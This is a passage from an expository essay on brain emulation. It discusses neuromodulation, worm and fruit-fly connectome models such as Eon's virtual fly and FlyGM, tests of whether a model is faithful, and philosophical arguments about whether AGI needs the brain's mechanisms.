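Only about 5 percent of the short-range peptide connections join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. Some of the most connected neurons in the peptide network have an ordinary number of synapses, and researchers know little about what several of them do. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, so a model built only from the synapse map might leave them out. But they have strong peptide connections to and from the rest of the nervous system, and the worm dies if they are killed.

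This peptide map comes mostly from gene activity and tests outside the animal, so it shows which cells could signal to each other but not how much peptide a cell releases, when, or how the receptor affects the cell that has it. Lappalainen and colleagues' tests on small artificial networks suggest that a map this dense also constrains a model less than a sparse one. The peptide map rules out about two thirds of the worm's possible connections, compared with more than 97 percent for the synapse map.

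A chemical map can reveal how a circuit works. Diao and colleagues studied pupal ecdysis, the sequence of movements a fly makes during one of its moults. The fly first makes rolling contractions of its abdomen, then swings vigorously to push out its head, and then enters a final phase. A hormone called ETH triggers the sequence and acts on neurons that release two more signals, CCAP and bursicon. Activating those neurons for one minute ended the contractions early and started the swinging.

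The team then marked the neurons with receptors for CCAP and for bursicon, and found almost no overlap between the two groups. When they silenced the bursicon targets, the pupae did not move at all, although their hearts kept beating. Silencing the CCAP targets left only weak, irregular contractions. The bursicon targets include no motor neurons and few cells that respond to ETH, so they must lie between the ETH targets and the motor neurons. The bursicon targets also produced a left-right rhythm, much like the swinging, in a nervous system removed from the animal. Diao and colleagues conclude that the targets of the three signals form an input layer, a layer that generates the rhythm, and an output layer that drives the muscles. They identified these layers by tracing receptors, without a synaptic wiring diagram.

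### Gap junctions, glia and plasticity

Gap junctions are hard to see in electron microscope images, so a connectome may miss many of them. Minnick and colleagues had to add a missing one to their fly model by hand. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) models 15 neurons that control whether a worm crawls forwards or backwards. In the model, a gap junction pulls two cells' activity together in proportion to the difference between them, whereas a chemical synapse passes a signal one way and only when the sender is active. With the connections' signs and strengths fitted to brain recordings, the model switched direction much as real worms do. Morrison and Young think the two kinds of connection play different parts in the switching.

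Astrocytes, a type of glia, exchange signals with neurons and regulate how synapses work and change, according to *Connectomes*. In 2025, Thomas Papouin's group at Washington University in St. Louis reported that norepinephrine, a neuromodulator linked to alertness, weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus by acting on astrocytes, which then send a second chemical signal to the neurons. A map of only neurons and synapses leaves out these astrocytes.

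A connectome may contain the results of past learning, as connections that grew or disappeared, but it doesn't include the plasticity rules by which connections change. A model without these rules, such as the minimal emulation described earlier, can't learn new skills. A worm can learn within a single one-minute trial, as *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out, so even a map of its activity averaged over many trials misses part of what it does.

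### Can a model add the missing signals?

Supporters of emulation can reply that none of this is an obstacle in principle. A connectome omits neuromodulators because electron microscopes don't show where they go, but other instruments can help supply that information. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues' map is a wiring diagram with molecular labels, and the software platform *CeDNe* already combines the worm's wiring with its gene expression, peptide signals and recorded activity.

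Some omissions may also be harmless for a particular purpose. Lappalainen and colleagues list electrical synapses, neuromodulation and glia among the influences on real neurons, but their fly model, which leaves these out, still agreed with many experiments on vision.

A model may not need to follow every modulator molecule. In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) simulated a network that controls four legs and switched it from a gallop to a trot without changing which neurons connect. Two neurons for each gait inhibit the motor neurons. Modulation makes one pair fire in bursts, which imposes that pair's gait on the legs, while the other pair fires steadily.

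Fyon and colleagues summarise the seven types of ion channel in each simulated neuron with three numbers, which describe the cell's feedback on fast, slow and very slow timescales. Together, these numbers predict whether the cell will fire steadily, burst or stay silent. A controller adjusts some of the channels until the three numbers reach their targets. It worked in 200 networks whose channel densities varied up to fivefold. This supports the idea that a few variables can summarise a modulator's effect, although the network is a simplified design, partly meant for robots, rather than a model of a particular animal. A version with only one neuron for each gait produced no stable gait, so wiring still limited what modulation could do.

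The storage and computing needed to track modulators would probably be manageable. A model that tracked the concentrations of 100 modulators in cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide would need 140 billion numbers for a human brain of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, or roughly one for every 700 synapses in a brain with 100 trillion. If the concentrations varied too sharply for cubes of that size, the model would need smaller ones, and cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide would raise the total to 140 trillion.

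Finding out what each modulator does to each kind of cell is much harder. Proctolin and CabTRP switch on the same current but affect the stomach differently, so a list of receptors is not enough without knowing the cells they act on and the state of the circuit. Fyon and colleagues also note that cells that behave alike can have very different mixtures of ion channels, and so can react differently to the same change. Their controller works despite this because it adjusts each cell according to that cell's current state, whereas a fixed dose would be unreliable. Modulators also act together. There are 4,950 possible pairs of 100 modulators, and each pair would have to be tested on the human brain's many cell types.

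Marder objects more generally that each detail added to a model brings its own approximations and unknowns, so models can become more wrong as they become more realistic. This is a good reason to add a signal only when it improves predictions, which modellers can test. OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026) proposes to add 31,479 neuropeptide interactions to its worm model as a slow layer on top of the synapses. The main test is whether this layer reproduces the differences that Randi and colleagues measured between normal and mutant worms, with a correlation above 0.3. The model could fail this test, although 0.3 is a low threshold and a slow layer may miss the peptide signals that act within a second.

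The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that neuromodulation rules out emulation. In the worm it is also fairly convincing in practice, because the receptor map exists, researchers can stimulate nearly every neuron in the head, and a model with fitted strengths already predicts most of the reproducible response. However, the wiring, gene expression and activity data come from different worms. For a human brain, the reply is still a research plan. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide diffusion may suit the worm because it is so small, and that distance might limit the speed, strength or reach of these signals in larger brains. If so, modellers could leave out some of the longest-range connections, but they would have to measure those limits in mammals.

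## Running a wiring diagram: the worm and the fly

Several teams have turned a connectome into a working model, and some have attached the model to a simulated body. The results range from a simulated worm that crawls in zigzags to a fly that walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats. How much we can learn about the wiring from such a model depends on which of its parameters came from the animal, which the builders chose by hand and which came from training.

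### From OpenWorm to a closed loop

OpenWorm's builders divided their simulation engine into modules so that contributors could improve one part without rebuilding the rest (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). The project had no central funding, and by 2018 more than 90 volunteers in 16 countries had contributed.

That year Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in a later paper also titled *OpenWorm*, explained how the parts fitted together. A program called c302 simulated the neurons and the muscle cells they contact. A second program, Sibernetic, converted the rise in calcium in active muscle cells into forces on a soft body surrounded by fluid. The body moved, but the team had set the voltages of the neurons that started this chain by hand, and the neurons received no sensory feedback from the body. The team had electrical recordings for only a small minority of the worm's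 ion channels, so it planned to fill the gaps with data from related channels in other animals. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the model was not yet detailed enough for biological research. The simulation showed that software could pass activity from neurons to muscles to a moving body, but not that the worm's wiring produces crawling.

Later models added the missing feedback. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes one of them, modWorm, which simulates the complete connectome and lets the body's posture influence the neurons. The model reproduces crawling forwards and backwards.

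BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, also runs as a closed loop, in which the neurons move the body and the body's surroundings affect the neurons. Its builders reused OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and body, and simplified the fluid physics so that the animation runs in real time at 30 frames a second. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team first built each neuron from data on its shape and electrical behaviour, then connected the neurons according to the connectome. At that stage they called the model "only structurally accurate", because the network's activity was unrealistic. They then adjusted the strength of the connections, and whether each one excites or inhibits, until the activity looked realistic.

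The adjustment supplied much of what a connectome leaves out. BAAIWorm therefore shows that the worm's wiring is compatible with realistic activity, but many other settings might have fitted equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues report that when the team removed the neurons' branches, or the synapses and gap junctions between cells, from the finished model, activity across the network changed and the simulated worm crawled forward less well. The model therefore depends on those parts, but researchers would have to make matching changes in live worms to find out whether the animal depends on them in the same way.

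### A fly brain with one free parameter

The best-known fly model relies far less on fitting. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from the connectome of one adult fly's brain. (The finished map has 139,255 neurons, which is why people often give the model's size as 140,000.) Every neuron is the same integrate-and-fire cell:

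dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, g is the input it is receiving, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. When a neuron fires, the input g of every neuron it contacts rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between them if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The equations imply that one excitatory spike raises the receiving cell's voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts per synapse, about 9 milliseconds after it arrives. A single spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

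The signs of the connections came from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. The only free parameter was the 0.275 millivolts, and the other settings came from earlier work on flies. The team chose the 0.275 value so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

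The feeding circuit therefore helped to set the model, but only through one number. With that number fixed, the team could stimulate or silence any neuron in the simulation and then do the same in real flies, using light to switch chosen cells on or off. The results for feeding were mostly good:

- **Cells known to respond to sugar:** The model correctly predicted that all ten known types respond. It also identified eight of the ten as able to trigger feeding movements, but only three of the five that feeding requires.
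- **New screen:** Of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would activate MN9. Ten of them did. So did four of the 95 types that it predicted would not.
- **Water:** Silencing cells that the model identified as necessary for drinking reduced the fly's response to water in five of six cases. Silencing cells that it identified as unnecessary made no difference in four of five.
- **A taste nobody understood:** Scientists suspected that neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to salt. The model predicted that they suppress feeding, though not when sugar is strong, and both predictions were right.

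Grooming is a better test because the team had not used it to choose the free parameter. Flies clean their antennae when neurons at the base of the antennae detect touch or vibration. When the team stimulated 147 of these neurons in the model, it identified the cells that earlier experiments had linked to grooming. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of those cells, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that the first group would excite the cell strongly and the second hardly at all, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. Synapse counts alone would not have predicted this result. In the model, three inhibitory neurons appear to cancel the second group's effect, but nobody had tested that explanation.

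Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent were right. That figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the 106 cell types in the screen have no effect on MN9. Always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 87 percent of those cell types, compared with 95 percent for the model. On the predictions outside the screen, the model was right 84 percent of the time, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

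This result depended on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection weights among the neurons, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real weights. Raising or lowering the free parameter by 30 percent cut accuracy to 88 and 85 percent, respectively. The model was more sensitive to whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory. Treating glutamate as excitatory stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding and raised false alarms in the screen from 1 to 16 percent.

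Several of the model's errors fit the gaps in information described in earlier sections. The Usnea cell type is essential for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the team blocked neuropeptide processing in Usnea cells, feeding was impaired as if the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably signals with a peptide. The Phantom cell type triggers feeding in real flies even though it inhibits its targets, perhaps by releasing other cells from inhibition. The model couldn't reproduce this because its neurons are all silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent cell has no effect. Shiu and colleagues trust the model's broad differences between conditions but not its exact firing rates.

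The model has no body, and it predicts only how signals travel from a few senses to a few output cells over about a second. It shows that the wiring, together with whether each connection excites or inhibits, can account for a surprising amount of a simple reflex. A fly does much more, and most of its behavior depends on its recent history.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly in a sandpit. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Dots flicker beside the fly in the shape of a fly brain. A few days later Michael Andregg, the chief executive, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

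The company then published a technical account. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a combination of existing parts: Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion vision, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, is now Eon's head of engineering. The system repeats a cycle:

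1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

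Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon uses only a handful. Cells called DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and aDN1 starts grooming. MN9, a motor neuron, starts feeding.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. Eon left these neurons out and moved the legs with controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate the walking of real flies. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They also fed the vision model's activity into the brain model, but Eon calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The virtual fly can't learn, and it has no hunger, tiredness or other internal state, so the same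 sugar always has much the same effect. Eon says its results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script could produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body model can hide mistakes in the brain model, because the walking controller turns even a badly timed signal into a tidy step. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the vision model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

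These objections are right about the video, but they don't apply to the evidence that Shiu and colleagues had already gathered for the feeding and grooming circuits. The best-supported part of the virtual fly therefore predates Eon's work. Eon reported no comparison with a model whose connections had been shuffled, which would have been an easy way to find out how much the wiring contributes to the behaviour on screen.

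Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope answers that, on this view, any model that includes some anatomy is a partial upload, including Shiu and colleagues' earlier model. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. By the definitions used here, the system is a partial brain model that chooses between a few ready-made actions, not a whole brain emulation or a faithful simulation of a fly's behaviour.

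### The digital sphinx

Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues responded to Eon's announcement within about two weeks with the hybrid of worm and fly described earlier. They had started the project a few months before the announcement and hurried to finish it afterwards.

The brain was a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The body was a simulated fly with 42 motors in its legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles and speeds of its joints. The team sent random mixtures of the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without matching any sensor to a suitable cell. They used reinforcement learning to train the decoder, the network that turns motor-neuron activity into leg movements. This method adjusted the decoder by trial and error to increase a reward for moving like real walking flies, and it left the worm's connections unchanged.

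As the legs swing, the sensor readings rise and fall, and so does the activity of the worm's neurons. The decoder only has to learn which pattern of activity goes with which stage of a step. This is called reservoir computing, in which a fixed network mixes its inputs into many different signals and a trained decoder picks out the useful ones. Almost any network will work if its signals are varied enough.

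Walking is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful when a trained decoder turns the model's signals into movement, because the decoder is trained to produce walking from whatever signals it gets. An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Suppose that a faithful model would walk convincingly 95 percent of the time, and that a wrong one with a trained decoder would do so 90 percent of the time. Someone who initially gave a model a 50 percent chance of being faithful should move only to about 51 percent after watching it walk. If a wrong model almost never walked, the same observation would be nearly conclusive.

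The three reviewers whose comments eLife published alongside the preprint accept the warning but find gaps in the experiment. One wanted a comparison with a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. Brunton and colleagues say a random network would work equally well but did not test one. Two reviewers suspected that walking was an easy case. Worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, so their wiring may be good at rhythms, and a decoder could have turned a worm rhythm into a fly rhythm. Flying towards a visual target or remembering a direction might be much harder to produce with a worm's wiring. If so, lifelike behaviour would be better evidence on harder tasks, though nobody has measured how quickly the difficulty rises.

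A reviewer also pointed out that the warning applies to any model with many trained parameters, including more careful work than Eon's. That seems correct, and it is a problem for brain emulation in general, because every connectome model needs parameter values that the wiring doesn't provide. Some modellers defend training as a stand-in for the tuning that happens as an animal develops, but training might not produce the same values as development.

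### Does the real wiring do any work?

Turaga's suspicion that any random network would do is testable. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained networks with different wiring to control the same simulated fly. Their model, FlyGM, is built around the fly's connectome and keeps its connections fixed. Training adjusts how each neuron responds to its inputs, how the body's sensors feed into the network and how the network's outputs drive the body. They trained each network first to imitate an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning.

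They compared FlyGM with a shuffled connectome in which each neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs, a completely random network of the same size, and a standard artificial network with more adjustable parameters. The table shows how many degrees, on average, each fly's body was off from the correct direction. Turning speeds are in radians per second, and 7 is slightly more than one full turn per second.

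| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome with signs and synapse counts | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly connectome, all connections equal | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled connectome, all connections equal | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Standard artificial network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |

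The network with the fly's wiring performs best in every column. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because neither network has signs or synapse counts, and the connectome is still ahead. Each network was also trained separately, which avoids the problem Liu found, where a shuffled network fails only because its parameters suit different wiring. The random network's collapse in the fastest turns is evidence against the idea that any network would work.

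The lead is smaller than it first appears. Jin and colleagues also tested versions of FlyGM in which neurons had no individual settings. The version with all connections equal had an error of 13.2 degrees in the fastest turn, about the same as the shuffled network's 13.6. The shuffled network kept its individual settings, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the connectome, but the wiring alone gave little help on the hardest task.

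FlyGM also doesn't model a fly's brain faithfully. It feeds the same compressed summary of the body's senses to every sensory neuron, whether that neuron serves an eye or a leg. It treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory, and their model lost the effect of bitter tastes when they made it excitatory. About a quarter of the fly's neurons probably use glutamate, so if Shiu and colleagues are right, FlyGM has the wrong sign for a large part of the brain and still beat every control. The connectome may have helped through its general layout, for instance because related neurons are close together in the network, while the details of what each neuron does made little difference.

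Copying a brain's wiring doesn't always help. In 2021 Goulas, Damicelli and Hilgetag built recurrent networks with the connection patterns of several species' brains and trained them on tests of working memory. These networks did no better than randomly wired ones. The tasks may explain why this result differs from that of Jin and colleagues, who used a fly's wiring to control a fly's body. There is no particular reason for a brain's wiring to suit an artificial memory test.

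Evidence that doesn't depend on a trained decoder is more convincing. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that produce the rhythm of walking. A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input, and nobody had identified the one for walking in any animal. They simulated the fly's nerve cord, stimulated descending neurons one type at a time and looked for rhythmic activity in the neurons that move the legs. Stimulating one type, DNg100, produced a rhythm. They then removed neurons from the simulation until they had a small circuit that still produced the rhythm.

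Because the rhythm appeared in the motor neurons themselves, no trained network could have added it. Experiments on animals support this result. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes two studies suggesting that a dedicated network in the nerve cord lets even headless flies walk. A connectome can also suggest a cell's function without simulation. According to *Connectomes*, researchers used wiring alone to divide Dm3, a type of visual neuron, into three subtypes and predict that it helps flies see shapes. Recordings later confirmed this.

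### How little of the connectome a behaviour uses

A model's behaviour can depend on the real wiring and still test very little of it. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the 4,604 neurons in Pugliese and colleagues' released simulation are needed for the walking rhythm. The published small circuit has 148 neurons: the stimulated DNg100 cell, 144 motor neurons and three neurons in between. It produced a good enough rhythm with all 32 sets of parameters that they tested and had not used in their search.

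Removing any one of the three in-between neurons from this small circuit made the rhythm fail in all 32 runs. Replacing one of the three with its counterpart on the other side of the body also made it fail. But a neuron that the published circuit leaves out could stand in for one of the three in 31 of the 32 runs. Adding 73 randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. Unlike the full simulation, the small circuit reportedly doesn't change its rhythm with the strength of the stimulus.

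The answer also depends on how strict the test is. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the definition of success, from a strong average rhythm to a rhythm in enough separate motor neurons, their search kept a largely different set of neurons. Excluding the stimulated cell and the motor neurons, the two solutions used 11 different neurons between them, and only three were in both.

They then tried a simulation of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, with 176,422 neurons. They kept all 18,752 sensory and motor neurons and tried to remove the rest without changing how the motor neurons respond to the senses. They could remove 62,844 neurons with almost no effect, whereas removing the same number at random ruined the response. When they let the response lose nearly half of its match with the original, they needed only 93 neurons besides the sensory and motor ones. Without those 93,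 the simulation failed every time.

These results apply to simplified models and to one narrow measure of success each, so they don't mean that a fly could manage with 148 neurons, or with 93 between its senses and its muscles. Mahdavi and colleagues stress this, and in an earlier model that lacked inhibitory neurons, their search did no better than removing neurons at random. About 97 percent of the neurons in the walking simulation could be wrong or missing without spoiling the rhythm, so a convincing walk in an emulation leaves most of the brain model unchecked.

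### Tests that an imitation should fail

One of the eLife reviewers asked how Brunton and colleagues could have known their model was meaningless if they had not built it that way. If they had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected its senses properly, would anything in the results have revealed a bad model? Three kinds of test would help detect one.

A model can be tested against neural activity that its builders did not use. Training a decoder rewards only the body's movement, so it does not require individual neurons to behave like real ones. Researchers can record from a live animal, withhold the recordings from anyone fitting the model, and then compare them with the model's activity cell by cell. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a virtual fly has the internal compass that real flies use to track their heading. Lappalainen and colleagues' vision model has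 passed a test of this kind for many cell types. The pass mark should allow for differences between animals, because no model should have to predict a fly's activity better than another fly of the same type does.

A faithful model should respond as the animal does when researchers silence or stimulate the same neuron in both. Shiu and colleagues tested this for feeding, and their model's errors with Usnea and Phantom were informative. Researchers could do the same for walking by silencing the three in-between neurons one at a time in live flies and in the full simulation. The small circuit needs all three to produce the walking rhythm, but the full simulation also contains a neuron that can stand in for one of them, so silencing the replaceable one might not stop the rhythm. The test works only for effects that the builders did not put in. Silencing oDN1 in Eon's fly would remove its forward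 drive, but only because Eon programmed oDN1 to control speed.

An imitation is most reliable near the examples it learned from, so untrained behaviour is better evidence for a brain model than equally good trained behaviour. Minnick and colleagues' untrained fly found most of the odours in its arenas, and its failed escape circuit showed where the model was wrong. Eon's brain model activates escape neurons when it receives signals for an approaching object, but the company has not connected them to the body. A fair test would be to connect them without further tuning and compare the escape with a real fly's. A harder test would be to change the simulated fly's state, for example by making it hungry, and see whether its choices change as a real fly's do.

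Each test also needs a control, which is to run it on a shuffled connectome that has had the same amount of tuning. If the shuffled version passes too, researchers can't learn anything about the wiring from that test. Results apply only to the behaviours and cells tested, as the walking circuit shows.

A model that copies a particular animal would also have to reproduce what that animal had learned. If a fly was trained to avoid a smell, its model should avoid that smell too, while a model of its untrained sibling should not. None of the models described here attempts this. Shiu and colleagues' model comes from one fly's brain, but each synapse in it has the same strength, and nothing in it distinguishes a memory from ordinary variation in the wiring.

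This kind of testing is practical in worms and flies because researchers can breed animals with neurons that can be switched on or off, and test hundreds of them. It would be much harder for a human emulation, because doctors can't silence thousands of chosen neurons in a volunteer. People would be tempted to judge the emulation by talking to it, but the diary-trained language model described earlier might pass that test too.

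## Separating function from implementation

A brain model that fails every test of faithfulness might still perform some tasks well. A doctor studying epilepsy needs a model that works the way a brain does, but an engineer building an intelligent machine may only need one that can do the same things. Whether the engineer can ignore the brain depends on how far a different mechanism can produce the same function.

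### Marr's three levels

David Marr's 1982 book *Vision* described the usual way of separating function from implementation, which is to analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its procedure and how it represents information, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. The table compares an abacus and a computer chip adding 27 and 15.

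| Level | Japanese abacus | Computer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition: 27 + 15 = 42 | Addition: 27 + 15 = 42 |
| Algorithmic | Decimal digits, usually from the left | Binary digits, from the right |
| Implementation | Beads on rods, moved by fingers | Transistors, switched by voltages |

Each rod of the abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one, so it can show any digit from 0 to 9. To add 15 to 27, the user sets 2 on the tens rod and 7 on the ones rod, then adds 1 to the tens rod, making 3. The ones rod has no room for 5 more, so the user subtracts 5 from it and adds another 1 to the tens rod. The rods now show 42.

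The chip stores 27 as 11011 and 15 as 1111. The simplest kind of adding circuit starts with the rightmost column, where 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, so it writes 0 and carries 1 to the next column. Repeating this for each column gives 101010, which is 42.

Marr's own example was a cash register. According to the course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, he put the theory of addition at its computational level, including the rule of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. These rules suit a shop because an empty basket costs nothing, the order of the items doesn't change the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, stress this part of the theory. A researcher has to look at a system's environment to explain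 why it computes one function and not another, and no amount of detail about transistors would help.

The same procedure can run on different hardware. Anyone can add in binary with a pencil, and the computer scientist Danny Hillis built a machine out of Tinkertoys that plays noughts and crosses. But Marr also noticed that some procedures suit some hardware better. A brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as cells, whereas the chips of his day had about as many connections as logic gates. The chips therefore often had to do one step at a time what a brain could do all at once.

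### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalism makes a similar separation for minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes an animal believe that it is hurt, want relief and nurse the wound. Likewise, anything that catches mice counts as a mousetrap.

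In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of example to attack the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. Silicon androids and Martians full of green slime might feel it too, if they existed. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

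1. Different kinds of physical state can realise the same kind of mental state.
2. If they can, that mental state is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So some mental states are not identical to any one physical kind.

The first premise is multiple realizability. Putnam needed only one example, because the theory covered every mental state.

David Lewis replied that each identity can hold for just one kind of creature, so pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can differ from week to week. Temperature also differs between systems. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature. Lewis could therefore identify human pain with a brain state while accepting that a different physical system could be in pain, so his reply gives no reason to think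 that a mind must be made of neurons.

Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) recounts an objection from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who complained that people describe pain roughly and brains in detail, then find that the pain matches across species while the brains do not. Humans and octopuses share both a kind of pain and a kind of brain if we describe both roughly, and share neither if we describe both in detail. Whether two systems do "the same thing" therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe them.

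Brain emulation also depends on multiple realizability. *Everything and More* points out that expecting a digital copy of a connectome to have a person's abilities assumes that other materials can do what neurons do. That assumption is weaker than functionalism, because someone could believe the copy would behave like the original without having a view about what a mind essentially is.

### The abstraction argument

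Together, these ideas suggest a short argument that AGI doesn't need the brain's mechanisms:

1. Intelligence consists in what a system can do.
2. What a system can do depends on the function it computes.
3. Different mechanisms can compute the same function.
4. So a system can be as intelligent as a person without the brain's mechanisms.

Intelligence is, almost by definition, what a system can do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that ordinary computers could be conscious, but he still defines intelligence by capabilities, borrowing the well-known phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". People who think real intelligence requires something more, such as understanding or feeling, would reject this premise, but then they are not talking about AGI in the sense of a system that can do the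 work.

The function a system computes has to include deadlines if it is to account for the system's abilities. A chess program that takes a century over each move can't play in a tournament, and a robot that works out how to catch a falling cup one second too late doesn't catch it. Physical tasks also require a body that can act on the result. For much mental work, the form of the output hardly matters. As Cao notes, a chess player doesn't care whether a machine shows its move on a screen, speaks it or moves the piece, because a person can easily translate one into another.

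Different mechanisms can certainly compute the same function when that function is addition, but for everything a person can do, this is certain only in a trivial sense. For example, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the table, even for the opening message.

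The argument shows that nothing in the idea of intelligence requires a brain. It doesn't show that another mechanism could produce intelligence with a realistic amount of time, memory and energy, or that engineers could find one that does. Addition is an unusually easy case, because mathematicians can write down exactly what an adding machine should compute, and nobody can do that for a human being. The best evidence on these practical questions comes from what existing AI systems can do.

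### Aircraft and birds

People often support the abstraction argument with an analogy. Aircraft fly without flapping, so a machine could think without neurons.

A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft that separated the two, with a fixed wing to hold it up and paddles to push it along, and most aircraft since have kept them separate. Inventors who copied flapping had much less success. People thus reproduced flight after dropping the most obvious part of the natural mechanism.

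However, the pioneers of flight did learn from birds. The Wright brothers watched how birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and twisted the wings of their gliders for the same purpose. They also tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. Aircraft and birds share the principle of staying up by pushing air downwards with a wing, though their mechanisms differ. The history of flight therefore supports borrowing the brain's principles at least as strongly as it supports ignoring the brain.

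The analogy is weaker in two other ways. First, flying is one ability, while AGI has to cover a wide range. Birds also land on twigs, find their own food, repair their injuries and reproduce, and no aircraft does all of that. The fair comparison is with a machine that can do nearly everything a bird does, which is much harder to build. Second, it is easy to tell whether a machine can fly, and engineers could measure lift directly and improve it a little at a time. Researchers have many tests of intelligence but disagree about what those tests measure.

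### Three meanings of "function"

The abstraction argument also depends on what "function" means. Two machines can give the same outputs but follow different procedures, as the abacus and the chip do. They can also follow the same procedure using parts that interact differently.

| Meaning of "function" | What a machine must share with a brain | What follows if intelligence depends on it |
|---|---|---|
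| Input-output behaviour | Its responses | No brain mechanism is necessary |
| Algorithm | Its steps and representations too | The brain's procedure is necessary, but not its cells |
| Causal organisation | The way its parts affect each other | The machine must emulate a brain at some level of detail |

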